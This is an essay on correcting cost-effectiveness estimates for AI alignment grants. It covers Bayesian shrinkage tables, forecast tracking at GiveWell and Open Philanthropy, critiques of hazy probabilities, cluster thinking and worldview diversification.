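Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, presents its early attention to AI as a success. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, it decided that AI was the most likely cause of the next change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Many AI researchers had begun to expect human-level AI within their lifetimes, but 80,000 Hours acted well before most people took the possibility seriously. It had also first written about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, six years before COVID-19.

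This is some evidence that arguments about importance can identify a problem early, even when nobody can measure the risk. The evidence would be stronger if Todd had scored every prediction that 80,000 Hours made, because a retrospective on two problems that became prominent is a selected sample, like a funder's list of its best grants. Rapid progress in AI is also only weak evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe.

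Todd's other example shows why choosing the right problem isn't enough. By his figures, COVID-19 killed more than 20 million people and cost over $10 trillion. He thinks it is unclear whether the world is any better prepared for the next pandemic. The warnings were correct, but that doesn't show that the people who followed 80,000 Hours' advice and worked on pandemics reduced the damage. Some may have, but finding out would require tracing what their projects changed.

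An early donor could have been right about AI's importance and still have funded a game that was never released, a fellowship whose participants would have entered the field anyway, or a company that sped up the race to build advanced AI. Early donors did have an advantage, because so little money was going to the problem that a good project could have had an unusually large effect. But AI's rapid progress is not evidence that any particular project had such an effect, which depends on what the project changed.

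## Correcting one estimate step by step

A donor with no record of what similar projects changed can still correct an estimate, but must guess how much to trust it. For example, 80,000 Hours' older figures work out to $87 per life saved through alignment work. GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, so at face value an alignment grant does about 57 times as much good per dollar.

The correction uses the weighted average that Karnofsky applied to charities in 2011, but on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. It needs three inputs, all invented here:

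- The prior has its centre at the health benchmark. Before seeing the $87, the donor thinks an alignment grant is as likely to do more good per dollar than GiveWell's charities as to do less.
- The prior has a standard deviation, s, of either half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3) or one order of magnitude (a factor of 10). The donor sees a 68% chance that the grant falls within that factor of the benchmark.
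- The estimate's error has a standard deviation, e, of one order of magnitude. There is a 68% chance that the estimate is within a factor of 10 of the truth, and a 90% chance that it is within a factor of 44.

| Step | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the estimate, log₁₀(57.5) | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Weight on the estimate, s²/(s² + e²) | 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Corrected logarithm, weight × 1.76 | 0.352 | 0.88 |
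| Median, 10 to the power of that logarithm | 2.25 | 7.6 |
| Remaining variance, weight × e² | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean, median × exp(variance × (ln 10)²/2) | 3.8 | 29 |
| Mean with a 20% chance of equal harm, × 0.6 | 2.3 | 17 |

The prior doesn't appear in the third row because the logarithm of its centre is zero. In the last row, a grant with an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing equal harm keeps 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, of its expected value. The estimate has risen from $87 a life to about $2,200 with the narrower prior and about $290 with the wider one.

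### Why the mean is higher than the median

After the correction, the donor still doesn't know how good the grant is. With the wider prior and no chance of harm, the median estimate is 7.6 times as good as the benchmark, give or take a factor of about 5. The grant is therefore as likely to be about 39 times as good as the benchmark as 1.5 times as good. Those two values average about 20, well above the median, and more extreme possibilities raise the mean to 29.

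About 65% of that mean comes from the 11% chance that the grant is better than the original estimate of 57. The grant also has an 11% chance of being worse than the benchmark. A donor who maximises expected value should use the mean, but should expect a typical grant to achieve about a quarter of that value.

### How much depends on the prior

Doubling the spread of the prior from 0.5 to 1 made the grant look more than seven times as good. The evidence was the same in both cases. The next table adds a narrower prior and a wider one:

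| Prior spread, in orders of magnitude | Weight | Median | Mean | Mean with a 20% chance of equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 29 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 26 | 213 | 128 |

With the narrowest prior, the chance of harm makes health charities the better choice. With the widest prior, the correction makes the grant look almost four times as good as it did at face value. The median estimate falls from 57 to 26, but enormous successes remain likely enough to raise the average.

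Part of this comes from setting the prior's median, rather than its mean, at the benchmark. The prior's mean is then 1.9 times the benchmark for a spread of 0.5 and 14 times for a spread of 1. So the donor with a spread of 1 already expected an alignment grant to be 14 times as good as a health charity before seeing any estimate. Donors who think alignment grants are on average only as good as health charities should set the prior's mean to 1 instead. The corrected means then equal the figures in the median column, and allowing for the chance of harm lowers 2.25 to about 1.35 and 7.6 to about 4.5.

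Nobody has measured the prior's centre or spread, so a donor can choose values for them that give almost any answer from slightly worse than bednets to over a hundred times better.

### Replacing the guesses with records

A funder with enough past grants could calculate these inputs. For each grant, it would divide the estimated impact by the later result and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms shows whether the estimates are too high overall, and their standard deviation is the estimate error. The spread of the results, after subtracting any measurement error, gives the spread of the prior.

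On average, the results of the six grants that GiveWell reviewed were about a quarter lower than expected, and the error had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude. With an error that small, the $87 estimate would get a weight of 0.61 or 0.86 instead of 0.2 or 0.5. An alignment funder can't use that 0.4 figure, because GiveWell had far better data to start from.

In 2007 Schuyler and Nieman adapted Smith and Winkler's method for the petroleum industry, where a company can model the whole population of projects it chooses from. GiveWell makes this kind of correction for deworming.

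Funders also need to write down their forecasts before they know the results, since it is easy to misremember what one expected. Open Philanthropy first experimented with this in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. In its form for grant write-ups, it suggests looking through the text for expectations or worries to turn into predictions, and each grantmaker can see a chart of their own calibration. According to Prieto, a write-up typically contains three to eight predictions. Some are about a later judgement, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert will consider the work "very good" after two years. Forecasts like that suit alignment research, which often has no simple output to count. Coefficient Giving has since closed its fund for forecasting projects, but still uses forecasts in its own grantmaking.

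GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages. One mistake it found was making forecasts that depended on its own future work. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would rate the chlorine dispensers as at least 6 to 8 times as cost-effective as giving cash. By then, it didn't have enough new data to update its estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast.

For alignment, such records can correct only the early links in the chain. Suppose the error of one order of magnitude has two independent parts, 0.6 from uncertainty about whether a team finishes a method and companies adopt it, and 0.8 from uncertainty about how much danger the method removes (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). Perfect knowledge of the early links would eliminate the first part, but with the narrower prior, the weight on the estimate would rise only from 0.2 to 0.28.

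Asking a second person to estimate the same grant independently can also reduce the error. If both estimates come to 57 and their errors are unrelated, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.33 and the median from 2.25 to 3.9. If half of the error variance is shared, for example because both people rely on the same guess about AI risk, the median rises only to 2.8.

GiveWell has invited outsiders to forecast the results of its grants on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for the most insightful comments, and said that commenters brought kinds of information it hadn't seen before. AI systems can also provide a second opinion cheaply. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes an AI forecaster that read an average of 39 web pages about each funding proposal and predicted one outcome for it. For a proposal that aimed to get work cited in two official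 government proceedings, the forecasts were 78%, 79% and 81%, apparently for no grant, $50,000 and $171,000. If so, the project would probably succeed even without a grant, and the larger grant would add only three percentage points to its chances. FutureSearch warns that these forecasts are not verdicts on the applicants, and that its system may neglect red flags that barely affect the predicted outcome.

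If the funder reviews only its favourite grants, its overall results will look better and less varied than they are. A random sample avoids this, but may miss the few great successes that determine how wide the prior should be.

### The case against putting numbers on deep uncertainty

Christian Smith used to be responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses. In his 2019 Coverage Critic essay, *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that a Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and measured results. But he objects to making up a prior when those data don't exist.

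Smith argues that probabilities are less useful when they are based on less experience. People have seen many coin tosses, so "50%" means something definite. An atheist who puts the chance of an all-powerful god at 2% probably can't explain why it isn't 0.5% or 4%, and other atheists might say 10% or 0.001%. All of these mean "unlikely" in conversation, but in a calculation they differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Smith calls such estimates hazy probabilities. When he tried to estimate the chance that people will simulate whole brains during his lifetime, he thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000.

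If a donor makes many such guesses and multiplies them, some causes will rank highest only because of ignorance or error. The calculation can also make the donor too confident in the result. Smith calls this method a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for something that is presented as a simple solution to a hard problem but requires something nobody has, in this case a well-founded prior.

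Smith gives the example of a vitamin programme that uses three times the dose tested in trials. An analyst who doesn't know how the benefit changes with the dose could assume a 50% chance that it rises more than proportionally and a 50% chance that it rises less. Smith would rather the analyst asked a vitamin expert than treated the two possibilities as equally likely.

He doesn't offer a formula of his own. He recommends looking at an opportunity through several models and trusting it more if it looks good in most of them. Bednets pass this test, because trials show they save lives, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and researchers understand how they prevent mosquito bites. He also suggests learning more about the subject, funding projects with quick, measurable results to test the models, and making society better able to handle problems nobody can predict. An alignment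 funder following this advice might favour experiments that produce results within a year, or institutions that would help in many kinds of emergency.

### Replies to Smith

One reply is that a funder who refuses to write a number down is still guessing. Choosing an alignment project because it "seems promising" still means comparing uncertain options and picking the one that looks best, so the optimizer's curse still applies. Smith agrees that it affects informal decisions. In titotal's view, replacing a calculation with a gut feeling adds another way to be wrong. A commenter on Smith's essay pointed out that Smith's own test, which favours the option that looks good in the most models, has the same weakness, because some of those models probably overrate it by chance.

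Smith answered that venture capitalists, who have a lot of money at stake, rarely seem to make Bayesian calculations. The commenter, a former intern at a venture capital firm, said that venture capitalists do use numerical estimates, and that these are cruder than the ones effective altruists use.

The same commenter argued that Bayesian methods already treat firm and shaky probabilities differently. Suppose one coin has landed heads 1,000 times in 2,000 tosses, and a second has never been tossed. Both may have a 50% chance of landing heads next. But after ten heads in a row, the probability for the first coin should barely move, while for the second it should rise to about 92% if every possible bias was equally likely at the start. Smith agreed that this idea was on the right track, but doubted that anyone could reliably say how shaky a probability is in the cases that worried him.

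The worked correction supports both sides. The spread of the prior expresses how firm the donor's beliefs are, and, as Smith says, nobody knows what it should be. But writing it down shows when the choice of spread matters. With spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2, the alignment grant beats the health charities even after allowing for harm, so a donor choosing between the two doesn't have to decide which of these spreads is right. The choice changes at a spread somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5. A donor who relied on judgement alone wouldn't know that the decision depended on whether alignment grants vary that little. The figures of 3.8 and 29 help to show this, even though neither should be trusted much.

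### Limiting the weight of a single argument

Karnofsky proposed a different way to handle uncertain numbers in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means combining everything into one chain of estimates and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means reaching a conclusion from each of several perspectives, then limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count towards the decision. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another then gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times better.

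He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space settlement more likely. The sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, once for possible errors and once for doubts about the organisation. The space estimate gets four cuts, of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for similar doubts and to account for expert opinion and track record. Together these divide it by 8,000. Even after such apparently cautious cuts, the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy to reach by counting enough future people. The cluster thinker counts the space estimate as one uncertain point in that charity's favour. Expert opinion, the better organisation and the better track record all favour the vaccine charity, so it wins.

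If a donor capped estimates at ten times the benchmark, an alignment estimate of $87 a life would count the same as one of $500. So would Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, which is 40,000 times better than the benchmark. The donor would no longer have to decide how far to believe the larger claim, but would also ignore the difference if it were real. Karnofsky would give an argument more weight if it became less uncertain, but not just because he found no flaw in it.

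He argues that long chains often leave out a condition or overestimate a probability, and that correcting these mistakes usually brings the answer closer to ordinary judgement. He also points out that good forecasting systems combine several models. If one model's result differed from the others' by a factor of 10 billion, the system's designers would suspect a programming error.

A reader of titotal's work objected that forecasting systems combine predictions, whereas Karnofsky wants to combine decisions. Averaging predictions doesn't limit the influence of an extreme one. If a donor gives 99% probability to a model where the alignment grant equals the benchmark and 1% to a model where it is 10,000 times better, the average is about 101 times the benchmark. So the success of forecasting systems doesn't by itself justify the limit, which is a separate rule for making decisions. Karnofsky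 doesn't consider either style ideal. He prefers cluster thinking for choosing what to do. For discussion and finding new ideas, he prefers sequence thinking because it makes assumptions explicit and allows surprising conclusions.

### Spreading money across worldviews

A large funder can also divide its money to avoid relying on one estimate. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, focused on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving divides its resources between them mainly by how credible it finds each one overall.

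Coefficient Giving acknowledges a strong case against dividing its money among worldviews. An investor diversifies to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist who wants to help others as much as possible can accept the risk of achieving nothing, and so should put everything into the best option. Coefficient Giving's main answer is that the worldviews may have no common scale. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters even a little may rank work on factory farming far above health programmes, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter will consider that work worthless. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement. Coefficient Giving calls this position controversial and accepts that dividing the money won't maximise impact by any single standard.

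That answer is weaker for the $87 estimate, which counts only people alive today and measures alignment and health in the same unit. Diminishing returns are a better reason to divide the money here. Coefficient Giving relied on them in 2016, when it thought it could transform several causes and didn't want to give up that chance by concentrating on one cause with rapidly diminishing returns.

How widely to spread the money depends on the same unmeasured prior. The $87 figure assumes logarithmic returns, so doubling spending from its current $1 billion a year would halve the value of the next dollar. If that dollar now does 2.3 times as much good as one given to health charities, the advantage disappears once spending reaches $2.3 billion a year. If it does 17 times as much good, the advantage lasts until $17 billion. Someone with $10,000 would give all of it to alignment in either case, and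 Coefficient Giving agrees that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. A funder with several billion dollars a year would have to divide its money if the multiple were 2.3, but might not have to if it were 17.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* argues for making this comparison explicitly, by estimating the relative value of projects in different areas and trying to equalise the value of the last dollar across areas and years. This would avoid moving money from a better project to a worse one just to keep a fixed share for each worldview. But it requires an exchange rate between the worldviews, and Coefficient Giving doubts that one exists. It also requires an estimate of the last dollar's value in each area. For alignment, that estimate could be 2.3 or 17 times the benchmark, depending on a prior that nobody has measured.
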